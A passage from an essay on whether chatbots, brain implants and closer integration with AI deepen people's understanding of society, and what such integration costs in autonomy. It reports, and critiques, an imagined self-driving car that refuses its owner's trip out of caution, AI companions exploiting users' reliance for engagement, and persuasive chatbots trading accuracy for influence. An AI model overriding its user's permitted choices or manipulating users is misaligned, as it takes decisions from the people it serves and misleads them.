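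Other trials are more favourable. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials, covering 955 students, of personalised learning aids based on language models. Students who used the aids scored about half a standard deviation higher on theoretical knowledge. But the review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low, and the trials differed so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a large loss to a very large gain. *The calculator analogy* reports that four larger reviews published in 2025 were also broadly positive. The results may differ from those of less favourable trials partly because a learning aid adds to a student's practice, whereas an assistant that finishes the task replaces it.

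Employers and teachers who see only what someone produced with AI's help cannot tell from it whether that person ended up understanding more or less. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests where nobody enforces a ban on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao then checked which of them qualified for two international competitions that prohibit AI and supervise entrants in person. The evidence is observational, but it fits the view that people who use AI to support their practice qualify for these competitions, while people who use it to avoid practising do not.

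### A summary or a list of links

People who ask about a bank or a new law usually want information more than a skill. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) compared learning from an AI summary with learning from ordinary search results, in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. They theorize that people come to know a subject well by finding sources and fitting them together, and that a summary spares them this work. Participants who used AI reported shallower knowledge, which the theory predicts even when the core facts are the same.

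In one experiment, 1,501 people read participants' advice without knowing how the writers had researched it. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that these readers found AI users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Writing advice is a rough test of whether people can explain a topic, since they have to choose what matters and put it in their own words. But readers' ratings don't show whether the advice was correct or whether the writer could have answered a what-if question. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out another weakness, that participants were paid regardless of how good their advice was. Someone who needs the loan has more reason to question a summary and open its sources.

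### What chatbots teach about politics

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the study closest to the question of understanding society. The researchers first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users said they had used one to look up politics or current affairs before the vote, which the researchers estimate is up to 13 per cent of eligible voters. Nine per cent of respondents named chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks, and 54 per cent named television.

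The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,147 British residents. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). They researched two of these topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated all the statements again. If someone's rating of a true statement rose from 4 to 5 and her rating of a false one fell from 4 to 3, she had become better at telling them apart. The other two topics served as a comparison, because research would not explain the same improvement on topics she had not researched.

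Researching a topic helped people tell true statements from false ones, and it made almost no difference whether they used a chatbot or search. In the paper's statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 units, perhaps 0.4 of a point on the seven-point scale. Using a chatbot instead of search added 0.02 units. Chatbot users also took slightly less time, about 18 minutes for both topics compared with 20 for people using search. The result held for all three model families in the trial (GPT, Claude and Mistral).

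The margin of error for the difference between chatbots and search runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Since the total effect was 0.26, chatbots might have taught people anywhere from about a third less than search did to about half more. This range is wider than the range of differences the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The trial is therefore good evidence that chatbots do not badly damage political knowledge over one session, but weaker evidence that they are exactly as good as search.

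In another experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed how well users told true statements from false ones, compared with the ordinary chatbot.

This evidence measures whether people believe true statements after using AI, not whether they can explain them. A participant may come to believe a true statement about crime rates without knowing why the rates changed or how a different policy would affect them. Everyone in the trial also had to research two topics, so it cannot show whether chatbots lead people to look up more or fewer things when nobody is paying them.

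Luettgau and colleagues list other limits: their study covered one country, one election and four topics, in short sessions with a few models. Their chatbots were not the newest kind, which usually search the web themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's account of the study, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, adds that models change with every release, so the result may not hold for later ones.

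Two American studies reached a similar conclusion and measured something a little closer to understanding. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people in two nationally representative samples to learn about crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or without help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users, but they comprehended what they had read better, the opposite of what Melumad and Yun's work would suggest. Readers can ask a chatbot about the parts they did not follow, which may make up for missing the benefit of piecing sources together.

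In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that had access to the official voter guide for California's November 2024 referendums. In the weeks around election day, they gave some voters this chatbot and others an ordinary digital version of the guide. Voters with the chatbot were better able to answer in-depth questions about the proposals, and those who started out less informed found it easier to get information. The voters were using the chatbot to answer the questions, so this is mainly evidence of how well people perform with AI. The chatbot also had a reliable official text to draw on, whereas the shopkeeper's chatbot has only the bank's letter, which does not mention the flood estimate.

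### When the chatbot wants to win the argument

A chatbot may have instructions to change people's minds, in which case being convincing is a poor sign of being right. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a series of large trials in Britain, adults discussed a political question with a model trying to persuade them of a chosen position. Nearly 77,000 people took part in 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

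*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that talking with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41 per cent more than reading a message it had written, and 52 per cent more for GPT-4.5. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the extra movement was about three or four points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

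This seems to conflict with Luettgau and colleagues, who found no harm from a persuasive chatbot. However, their participants were looking for information and were tested on factual beliefs, whereas the persuasion trials measured agreement with political opinions. A chatbot can change someone's opinion of a policy by mentioning only the true facts that favour it, and a test of factual knowledge would not detect this. The person's understanding would still be one-sided, because they could explain the policy's benefits but would be surprised by its drawbacks.

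### Feeling informed

People already overrate how well they can explain things, and AI might make this worse. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists who rely on AI risk illusions of understanding. These scientists may think they can explain a result when they can only obtain it, or that they have explored every hypothesis when they have explored only those that suit AI tools. For example, a researcher studying loans might have AI test thousands of patterns in a bank's data and never consider what the loan officers left out. Messeri and Crockett did not run an experiment to test how often this happens.

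Later evidence is mixed. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more mentally engaged but did worse on tests than students who used traditional methods, so feeling engaged was a poor guide to learning in that study. Yet the programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment reported learning less than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. Melumad and Yun's participants also reported shallower knowledge after using AI. In California, the chatbot reduced voters' overconfidence compared with the ordinary guide.

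So AI does not always inflate people's confidence, and people who have let it do the work sometimes notice that they learned less than they might have. But they may still misjudge how much they understand. Shen and Tamkin did not ask participants to write out a full explanation and then rate themselves again, the step that lowers people's ratings in Keil's experiments. A good experience with a chatbot also does not show that its answers were true. In the British survey, 87 per cent of people who had used one for political information thought it accurate, though nobody had checked the answers they received.

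### From one session to twenty years

None of these trials measures how a whole society's understanding changes over years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such a change would be hard to see. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Records of AI use cover enormous numbers of people, but they show what people did with AI and give little evidence of what they can do without it. The paper argues that nobody has the instruments to tell whether AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and it does not claim that this is happening.

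Adding up the results of short trials would not answer the question either, because an hour-long experiment does not capture whether people ask more questions or whether losses build up over time. Suppose a person learns 20 per cent less from each question she puts to a chatbot than from a web search, but asks three times as many questions because asking is easier. She would learn 2.4 times as much in total. A loss could also compound, since a programmer who never learned to find errors in one library will have more trouble with the next and be less help to a new colleague who asks her.

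The longer studies cover narrow groups. The Norwegian trial ran for three and a half years but followed 13 doctors, and Yao's eight years of records come from people who enter programming contests for pleasure or prestige. We can't learn much from either group about whether the shopkeeper's daughter, who has never prepared a loan application herself, will know what to ask a chatbot when the bank rejects one.

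People who don't use AI are also becoming harder to find for comparison. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, roughly a quarter to a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after a warning in the second pilot. Luettgau and colleagues note that most search engines now include AI summaries in their results, so anyone repeating their trial today would have to find one that doesn't.

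## Would closer integration with AI give a person more understanding?

Most of the people in those trials used a chatbot for a single session and then put it away. According to the integration argument, so loose a connection can't do much, and anyone who wants to understand a society run partly by machines will have to join her thinking to AI far more closely. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

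1. Society is too complex for one brain to model.
2. A brain's capacity is nearly fixed.
3. Extra capacity comes only from coupling the brain to other people and to machines.
4. Therefore whoever wants the most understanding must integrate.

Few writers spell out all four steps. The AI policy writer Dean Ball comes closest in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, where he says that augmenting people's brains is probably the only way to keep up with the complexity AI will unleash. He compares this to writing, arguing that before people could look at their earlier thoughts on a page, they must have found it very hard to establish a long chain of causes. Writing changed what they could think, and he expects AI to do the same.

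The premise about complexity is sound, since no one has ever held a model of a whole society in her head, though most people need much less than that. The premise about the brain is less certain. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the connections in a human brain could store at most 50 terabytes. A person who took in information at the speed of a memory champion, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Even if the 50-terabyte figure is far too high, as they think, the brain seems to have room to spare, and the limit is how fast a person can take in information.

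A fixed brain can also come to understand much more. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could then put about 16 of the roughly two dozen pieces back in place, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did hardly any better than the beginner. Her memory was ordinary, but years of study had taught her to see familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw single ones.

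The master learned this from other people and from books, so in one sense her extra capacity came from outside. But she wasn't connected to them while she looked at the board. If "coupling" covers everything a person learns from, the third premise is true, and reading a book is enough to satisfy it, with no connection afterward. If it means a link that has to stay open, chess masters are a counterexample to the premise. For the integration argument to support its conclusion, there must be a kind of understanding that a person has only while the link is open and that is still her own.

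### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued that a tool can become part of a person's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that it is part of his mind, and that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. An AI assistant that the shopkeeper consulted about everything might become part of her mind in the same way.

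Clark and Chalmers think a notebook qualifies only under certain conditions. Otto always has his with him, can easily find entries in it, and automatically accepts what he reads there. He also consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past, although Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this condition was necessary.

Automatic acceptance tends to get in the way of understanding. Suppose the shopkeeper's assistant tells her that the bank refused her loan because of her insurance. If she accepts this at once, as Otto would, the assistant meets the condition, but she gains only a true belief. She might instead ask what would have happened with a lower premium and check the answer against her own accounts. She would then begin to understand the refusal, but she would be treating the assistant as an adviser rather than as her own memory.

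A defender of the extended mind can reply that people also trust their memories automatically, and nobody thinks this prevents them from understanding. They learn when to doubt their memories. A woman who knows she is bad with faces will hesitate before identifying someone in court. Clark makes roughly this argument in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He thinks people naturally build thinking systems out of brains and tools, and now need better habits for deciding which tools to trust and when.

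This reply is reasonable, but those habits are easier to form about a memory or a notebook than about an AI assistant. Otto wrote every entry in his notebook himself, and the entries don't change overnight. The shopkeeper's assistant learned mostly from text she has never seen, and its supplier can replace it with another model overnight.

Clark cites a study of professional players of the board game Go as evidence that AI can enlarge people's thinking. The study covered more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made better and more original decisions after programs had surpassed the best humans. Players can't consult a program during an official match, so they must have relied on what they had already learned. This is encouraging for people who study with AI, but the players improved without staying connected to it, and better moves don't show that they could explain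 why the moves worked.

Closer integration with AI doesn't always help a person learn. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) says students who hand their coursework to chatbots are already merging with AI in a small way, and compares losing the chatbot to reversible brain damage. In a show of hands in a class of 350, two-thirds said they knew of a classmate who had used AI for a whole assignment, but this doesn't establish how many had done so. If Torres is right to call this a merger, students who hand over their coursework are more integrated with AI than their classmates and probably understand less of the course.

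Someone who accepts the extended mind may object that counting only the understanding inside a person's skull is arbitrary. But Clark and Chalmers were writing about belief, and their example is an address, which a person can remember without having to explain anything. Even if the assistant counts as part of the shopkeeper's mind, it matters to her whether she could still explain the refusal if the assistant broke down or the bank bought the company that runs it.

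### What a liver cell knows about the liver

A person could also integrate with AI by joining institutions in which people and AI systems work together. In his talk *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, Sandberg describes queues, markets and laws as inventions that extend human thinking, because they let people of limited ability solve problems that none of them could solve alone. He argues that if markets can extend people's thinking, so can software, especially AI.

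Sandberg is talking about coordination, which people can benefit from without understanding how it works. A person in a queue needs no theory of queues, and Hayek's manufacturers saved tin without knowing why it was scarce. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Sandberg comes closer to a claim about understanding. He hopes for "a kind of cyborg civilization" in which superintelligence guides and coordinates people, and suggests that people should debate ethical advice with smarter entities and share understandings with them. But he doesn't say that belonging to such a civilisation would by itself give people more understanding.

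In *Return to Eden?* (2015), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen predicts that people, machines and the internet will together form a global brain that knows everything necessary to solve humanity's problems. He attributes this knowledge to the network as a whole, so its individual members could still be poorly informed. He expects the global brain to help individuals develop their abilities and create new knowledge, but he also warns that people could lose abilities they have now through a passive way of life, and that some ideas could spread like parasites and make people lose touch with reality.

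*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, 2012) recommends linking advanced AI to the global brain for a different reason. The link is one of the paper's nine proposals for making AI more likely to share human values. If it worked, people might be safer but understand the machines no better than before.

The AI company Softmax also focuses on values. Its *Align to flourish* describes "organic alignment", in which individuals who depend on each other come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing. The main example is the body, where liver and muscle cells do different work but both serve the organism, which becomes a new individual with goals of its own. Softmax runs simulations in which simple agents learn to cooperate in small groups, and hopes eventually to extend the method to groups of AI systems and people.

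The comparison with cells is bad news for anyone who wants to join such a group in order to understand it. A liver cell is as integrated as anything could be, but it has no idea what a liver is for. People aren't cells, and a person in a well-run organisation may learn a great deal about it. But Softmax makes no claim that members would understand the group, and its example shows that close cooperation doesn't require them to. (Some biologists go further and ask whether people and AI could together become a new evolutionary individual, which matters more for autonomy than for understanding.)

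### A direct line to the brain

Other proposals would connect the brain to computers physically. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, argued in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge* that people and AI would have to combine, or they might become two species fighting for control. The Hyperdimensional essay quotes his warning that humanity could otherwise become a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Altman was worried about who would hold power. He also understood merging broadly, and according to Torres he thought it might begin with people becoming close friends with a chatbot.

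Brain-computer interfaces record the activity of nerve cells, stimulate them, or both. Elon Musk's company Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024. Two years later it had 21 people in its trials, mostly people with paralysis who use the implant to control a computer. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026 with about $250 million, some of it from OpenAI. It plans to reach more of the brain with less surgery, using ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of electrodes, and describes this as long-term research. The company says it wants to increase people's ability, agency and experience, but it doesn't promise that they will understand their society.

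Musk's case for Neuralink is about speed. In a 2018 remark quoted by Zheng and Meister, he said people have "a bandwidth problem" because they can communicate with computers only through their slow fingers. If he is right, a faster connection might let a person take in and use far more of the knowledge stored in AI systems, which would be a strong example for the third premise of the integration argument.

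### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister think the fingers are not the problem. They calculate how many possible actions a person chooses among each second, and count only differences that matter to the task. A fast typist produces two words a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so her rate is

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

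Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds no information. Researchers have found similar rates in tasks that barely involve the hands, such as memorising a shuffled pack of cards.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
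| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking (average over 17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

Zheng and Meister's figure of about 10 bits per second is rough, and some of their own estimates are several times higher. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an essay on the website of Paradromics, a company that makes these interfaces, Angle puts the limit more loosely at less than 50 bits per second across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Even 50 is tiny compared with what the senses take in, since the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and Meister told *Scientific American* that Musk could do as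 well with a telephone.

Results from implants so far are consistent with this, though they come from patients whose implants replace a lost ability. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient, whose implant has 1,024 electrodes, had reached 8 bits per second in a game of moving a cursor to targets. The company's engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

The estimate may also leave out unconscious processes. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), the neuroscientist Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Even if he is right, a higher rate for walking doesn't help a person understand an institution such as a bank.

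Unconscious learning would be more relevant if people absorbed facts about the world that way. Zheng and Meister used an old experiment on kittens to show how little information such learning might involve. The kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the visual parts of their brains adapted. Kittens normally see lines at every angle across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees. That change amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits of information, acquired over weeks. The calculation covers one simple feature of what animals see, so it can't rule out that people absorb much more about each other from years of ordinary contact.

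Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises a better objection, though he mostly agrees that implants won't speed up thought much. All the estimates come from people acting through a body, so plans or ideas might still flow faster inside the brain. Jiang distinguishes between how many signals an interface can record, how many brain states a computer can identify from them, and what the person means to express. More electrodes help a great deal with recording signals and somewhat with identifying brain states. But a word may be active in someone's brain only because she considered and rejected it, so she still has to choose and confirm what she wants to say.

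Understanding depends more on what goes into the brain than on what comes out. Jiang doubts that anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because it involves the particular hands, muscles and senses of the person who learned it. He sets aside whether a device could write facts and abstract concepts into the brain. The shopkeeper would need concepts more than skills, so his argument doesn't settle her case. Nobody has written a concept such as "surplus" into a person's brain, and neither Neuralink's trials nor Merge Labs' plans give much reason to expect it soon.

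Bits are also a poor measure of understanding, because a short message can convey a great deal to someone with the right background. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a word to an index number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. The number can be short because both already have the entry. In experiments where people describe abstract shapes to a partner, "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" soon becomes "the ice skater". Similarly, "premium now 4,100" explains the refusal to the bank's auditor, who knows the rule of 1.25, but means little to most other people.

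Even people don't share exactly the same concepts. Xie and Alanwar report a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that the others meant what they did. If an AI system's concepts differed from a person's by more than that, a fast connection would send signals that the person's brain lacked the concepts to interpret. The person would still have to learn those concepts, and so far people learn concepts at the usual pace.

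Greater speed would help her only a little with the volume of messages. The 2,000 messages a day that the agents might exchange about her shop, at 80 characters each, would contain about 160,000 bits, counted the same way as for the typist. Taking them in without stopping to think would require nearly four and a half hours at 10 bits per second, or about an hour at the fastest reading rate in the table. If the limit lies in her brain, an implant couldn't shorten that time. An AI system that picked out the dozen messages that mattered would save her nearly all of it, and she could read them on an ordinary screen, but she would depend on the system's choice of messages.

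### If two brains became one

The closest form of integration would join brains to each other. In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola describe how an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer, might make this possible. They assume that most of the cortex works by variations of one basic method, which an exocortex could copy, and that parts of the cortex naturally learn to exchange information with whatever they connect to. Two people's exocortices could then be connected, which might at least help them communicate better and at most merge their minds into one. Nobody has built an exocortex, and both assumptions are open to dispute.

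The telephone comparison is weaker here. The two halves of a human brain exchange signals through roughly 200 million nerve fibres, even though a person types at only 10 bits per second. So the speed at which people can express themselves doesn't limit how much one part of a brain can pass to another. If two people's brains could learn to work together as the two halves do, those people might share far more than they could put into words.

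But it isn't clear that either person would understand more. Suppose the shopkeeper merged permanently with the bank's auditor. The merged mind might understand shops and loans better than either woman had. If the shopkeeper no longer existed as a separate person, however, another mind would have that understanding. The integration argument may therefore fail for a complete merger, because the person who wanted more understanding may not survive it.

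Sotala and Valpola also suggest that people might copy and share memories without merging for good. This would suit the shopkeeper better, since she could disconnect and keep what she had learned. Whether she would understand it depends on what she received. A memory of the auditor concluding "it was the premium" would give her only the conclusion, as her nephew's remark did. To judge the florist's chances, she would need the auditor's knowledge of how premiums, surpluses and repayments fit together, connected to her own knowledge of shops. Sotala and Valpola don't show that a copied memory would provide this.

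### Who knows where the ship is?

Even without implants, groups can do intellectual work that no member could do alone. *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, describes one such group, the team that tracked the position of a large US Navy ship near land. Every few minutes, sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and telephoned the bearings to a colleague, who wrote them down. Another sailor, the plotter, drew a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship was where three lines met, or nearly met. The plotter could work without seeing the landmarks, and the sailors who sighted them didn't need to know where the ship was.

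On one trip into harbour, the ship's gyrocompass failed. Without it, the sailors could no longer measure a landmark's bearing from true north, only its angle from the ship's bow. To turn this angle into a true bearing, they had to add the ship's heading from a magnetic compass and two corrections for magnetism. That took three additions per bearing, or nine for a set of three bearings. If the ship holds its course, someone can add the heading and corrections once and use the total for every landmark, which takes five additions for the set.

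The sailors were under pressure, made mistakes and kept adjusting to what the others did. After about 30 bearings, they settled into a stable way of dividing up the sums, though nobody had deliberately worked out a better procedure. Hutchins concluded that the organisation had discovered this solution before any of its members had.

So a group can find and use a solution that none of its members could explain, but that doesn't settle whether the group understands it. In *Group Understanding*, Kenneth Boyd finds difficulties both in the view that a group understands something only if most or all of its members do and in the view that a group's understanding doesn't depend solely on theirs. In *Collective Understanding* (2020), Sven Delarivière argues that groups can understand because they can have the abilities people look for in an individual who understands.

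Delarivière's approach fits the account of understanding as a set of abilities. By that standard, the shopkeeper, the loan officer, the auditor and an underwriter would together understand the refusal if they met to discuss it. The same test should apply when some members of the group are AI systems. If a group can answer every what-if question about a subject, it would be odd to say it doesn't understand the subject because one member is a machine.

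But the shopkeeper then goes home. If she followed the conversation, she now understands more about lending. If she only supplied her turnover figures when asked, she understands no more than before, although she belonged to a group that understood everything. The premises of the integration argument give reason to think that people and machines together can comprehend more than a person alone. It doesn't follow that the person understands more, because a member of a group doesn't automatically understand what the group understands.

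Navy navigators often came to understand the whole process because of how the navy trained them. Sailors usually began with simple jobs such as taking bearings and moved up to more difficult ones. An experienced plotter had therefore done most of the other jobs and could often tell when someone else had made a mistake. A sailor who only took bearings was just as much a member of the team but learned far less. Likewise, a bank could move its loan officers through a series of jobs or keep them in one, with the same degree of AI integration either way.

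### Proofs before readers

In mathematics, machines can now show that a result is correct before any person understands it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts by a model not yet available to the public. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) imagine a world in which almost anyone could produce a similar batch for a few dollars.

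If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but the statement may fill only a page when the proof fills hundreds. She can then rely on the result as Hardwig relied on relativity, except that a program has checked the proof and anyone with a computer can repeat the check. She may still have no idea why the theorem is true. If she spent two weeks on each manuscript, she would need almost 28 years to read all 722.

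Lean can help her with some what-if questions. She can delete an assumption and run the check again, and if the check fails, she knows this proof needed the assumption. The theorem might still be true without it, because a different proof might not need it. To find out, she would look for a counterexample or ask the AI system for one. If the system answers such questions well, people and machines together may understand the theorem before she does.

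An earlier project shows how working closely with a machine can also increase a person's understanding. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking a long proof that he and Dustin Clausen had written, because he wasn't completely sure of it. A group led by Johan Commelin translated the hardest part into the proof assistant Lean within about six months. Scholze wrote afterwards that he had been unable to keep the whole argument in his head at once, and that he had learned from the project what made the proof work.

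The best evidence for the idea that closer integration with AI gives a person more understanding is that Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, couldn't keep a whole proof in his head and got help from the proof assistant Lean. But he learned from months of exchanges with the people formalising the proof, not from Lean itself. They had to break it into small steps, ask him about each gap and find simpler routes where the original was too tangled to formalise. When an AI system writes both the theorem and its Lean proof, nobody has to do that work to find out whether the theorem is true. A mathematician can still do it to learn why the theorem is true, with more help than Scholze had, but checking the theorem will no longer be a reason to spend six months on it.

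## What does integration cost in autonomy?

Peter Scholze gave up almost no autonomy by working with Lean. He chose which proof to check, argued with the people translating it and could have stopped at any time. Closer and more permanent integration could require a person to give up much more autonomy. Under the integration argument, that loss is acceptable because understanding requires it.

Suppose the shopkeeper gets an AI assistant to keep her accounts, order her stock and advise her on loans. After three years, she might have lost autonomy in several ways. One is that the assistant might have influenced what she believes and wants. If the company behind it earns commission from a lender, the assistant might keep showing her attractive refitted shops until she wants a refit she would never have thought of herself. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on AI companions, warns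 that these systems may exploit users' reliance to keep them engaged.

She might also find it hard to leave the assistant, because no rival product can read its three years of notes on her suppliers and customers. People can also become attached to an AI system. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) says teenagers become attached to companion chatbots because the software responds to what they say, remembers their past together and comes across as someone. The paper recommends letting users control what the chatbot remembers and take their data elsewhere, and giving them emotional as well as technical support when they leave.

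Finally, she might lose her independent judgement. She might no longer be able to tell whether a supplier's price is fair without asking the assistant, even if nobody has manipulated her and she could cancel it tomorrow.

A person can lose one part of autonomy and keep the others. For example, few people can judge tomorrow's weather for themselves, but forecasts don't change what people want from life, and people can easily switch forecasters.

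### A guardian for everyone

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people will give up their autonomy largely for convenience. As AI becomes better than people at more and more tasks, they will let it make more of their decisions, until deciding for themselves only gets them worse results. Institutions will then start to prefer the AI's decisions and resist human ones. People who no longer make decisions will get worse at making them, which will make it harder to take the decisions back. Krook assumes that the AI acts in people's best interests, so making AI share human values would not solve this problem.

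Krook's main comparison is with conservatorship, in which a court transfers a person's right to run their own affairs to a guardian. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years, touring and performing while her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule. Krook thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could end up as humanity's guardian. He also imagines a self-driving car that will do anything to prevent harm. One wet night, it refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the roads are dangerous.

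There is some evidence for the early steps. Krook mentions dating apps that are testing AI matchmaking, which would spare users from choosing among profiles. He also cites a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But the workers were describing their own thinking, and a survey can't show whether confidence in AI made them think less.

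The conservatorship comparison is weaker when applied to convenience. A patient who follows her doctor's advice keeps her autonomy as long as she can ask for reasons, get a second opinion or refuse treatment. Spears couldn't refuse her guardian, because a court had imposed him. Her case is therefore more relevant to Krook's claim that institutions will resist human decisions. If insurers refused to cover anyone who overrode her car's decisions, for example, a convenience would become almost compulsory.

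Krook's argument also depends on the AI knowing which outcome is better. It plausibly does when the choice is about avoiding a crash. But whether the shopkeeper should refit her shop or retire depends largely on what she wants, and an assistant that serves her interests has to find this out from her. Finding out what she wants protects her only if the assistant hasn't already shaped it.

Krook holds that no reward could compensate for a loss of autonomy. This claim is too strong, since people willingly take jobs where they can't choose where to be all day. The argument would still have force if he claimed only that a large and permanent loss needs a very good justification.

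### Depending on others

Krook defines autonomy as a person's capacity to determine the course of her own life without external control. Many feminist philosophers are suspicious of such accounts if they suggest that an autonomous person is self-sufficient. Their alternative, relational autonomy, starts from the fact that other people shape everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes Jennifer Nedelsky, who says that relationships with parents, teachers and friends, rather than isolation, enable people to be autonomous. The shopkeeper, for instance, learned to judge a loan by sitting with her bank manager. An AI assistant that explained why she was refused a loan and helped her contest the decision could also increase her autonomy, especially if she couldn't afford an accountant.

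Relational accounts treat some dependence as harmful. One of their hard cases is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves house for his job and hardly forms any interests of her own. She seems content. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, so her preference for deferring to him seems autonomous. Many feminists find this hard to accept. Jon Elster describes a related case, in which a fox finds it can't reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them.

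A contented user of an AI assistant might resemble the wife or the fox, so her satisfaction isn't good evidence that she is autonomous. Andrea Westlund proposes that people who accept a subordinate role can be autonomous if they are answerable to others for their commitment to it. By that standard, it would matter whether the shopkeeper could defend the refit to a sceptical friend or only say that the assistant had recommended it.

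Some relational accounts go further and count good social conditions as part of autonomy itself. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, objects that, under bad conditions, these accounts recommend actions that reinforce oppression. For example, an official who believed that heavy users of AI had no autonomy might feel entitled to overrule their choices for their own good.

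*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on assistive technology, argues that who sets the terms matters more than whether a person acts alone or with help, and it does not treat reliance itself as the problem. It counts a person as dependent if she lacks the power to pursue her own aims, which can be true even when she does everything herself. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* adds that a person can share authority over her own choices with others, but her power to do so depends partly on their recognising her authority as equal to their own.

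The relational reply shows that integration doesn't necessarily reduce autonomy, but it is less reassuring about AI products sold by monthly subscription. A good teacher tries to help her pupil stop needing her, whereas a company that sells subscriptions loses money when its customers stop needing the product.

### How a bacterium became a mitochondrion

Some partnerships in the history of life have permanently ended one partner's independence. In a major evolutionary transition in individuality, units that once reproduced on their own become parts of a larger individual that reproduces as a whole, as when single cells became parts of bodies. Earlier, two kinds of microbe joined to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. One of them, a bacterium, became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and has lost most of its genes.

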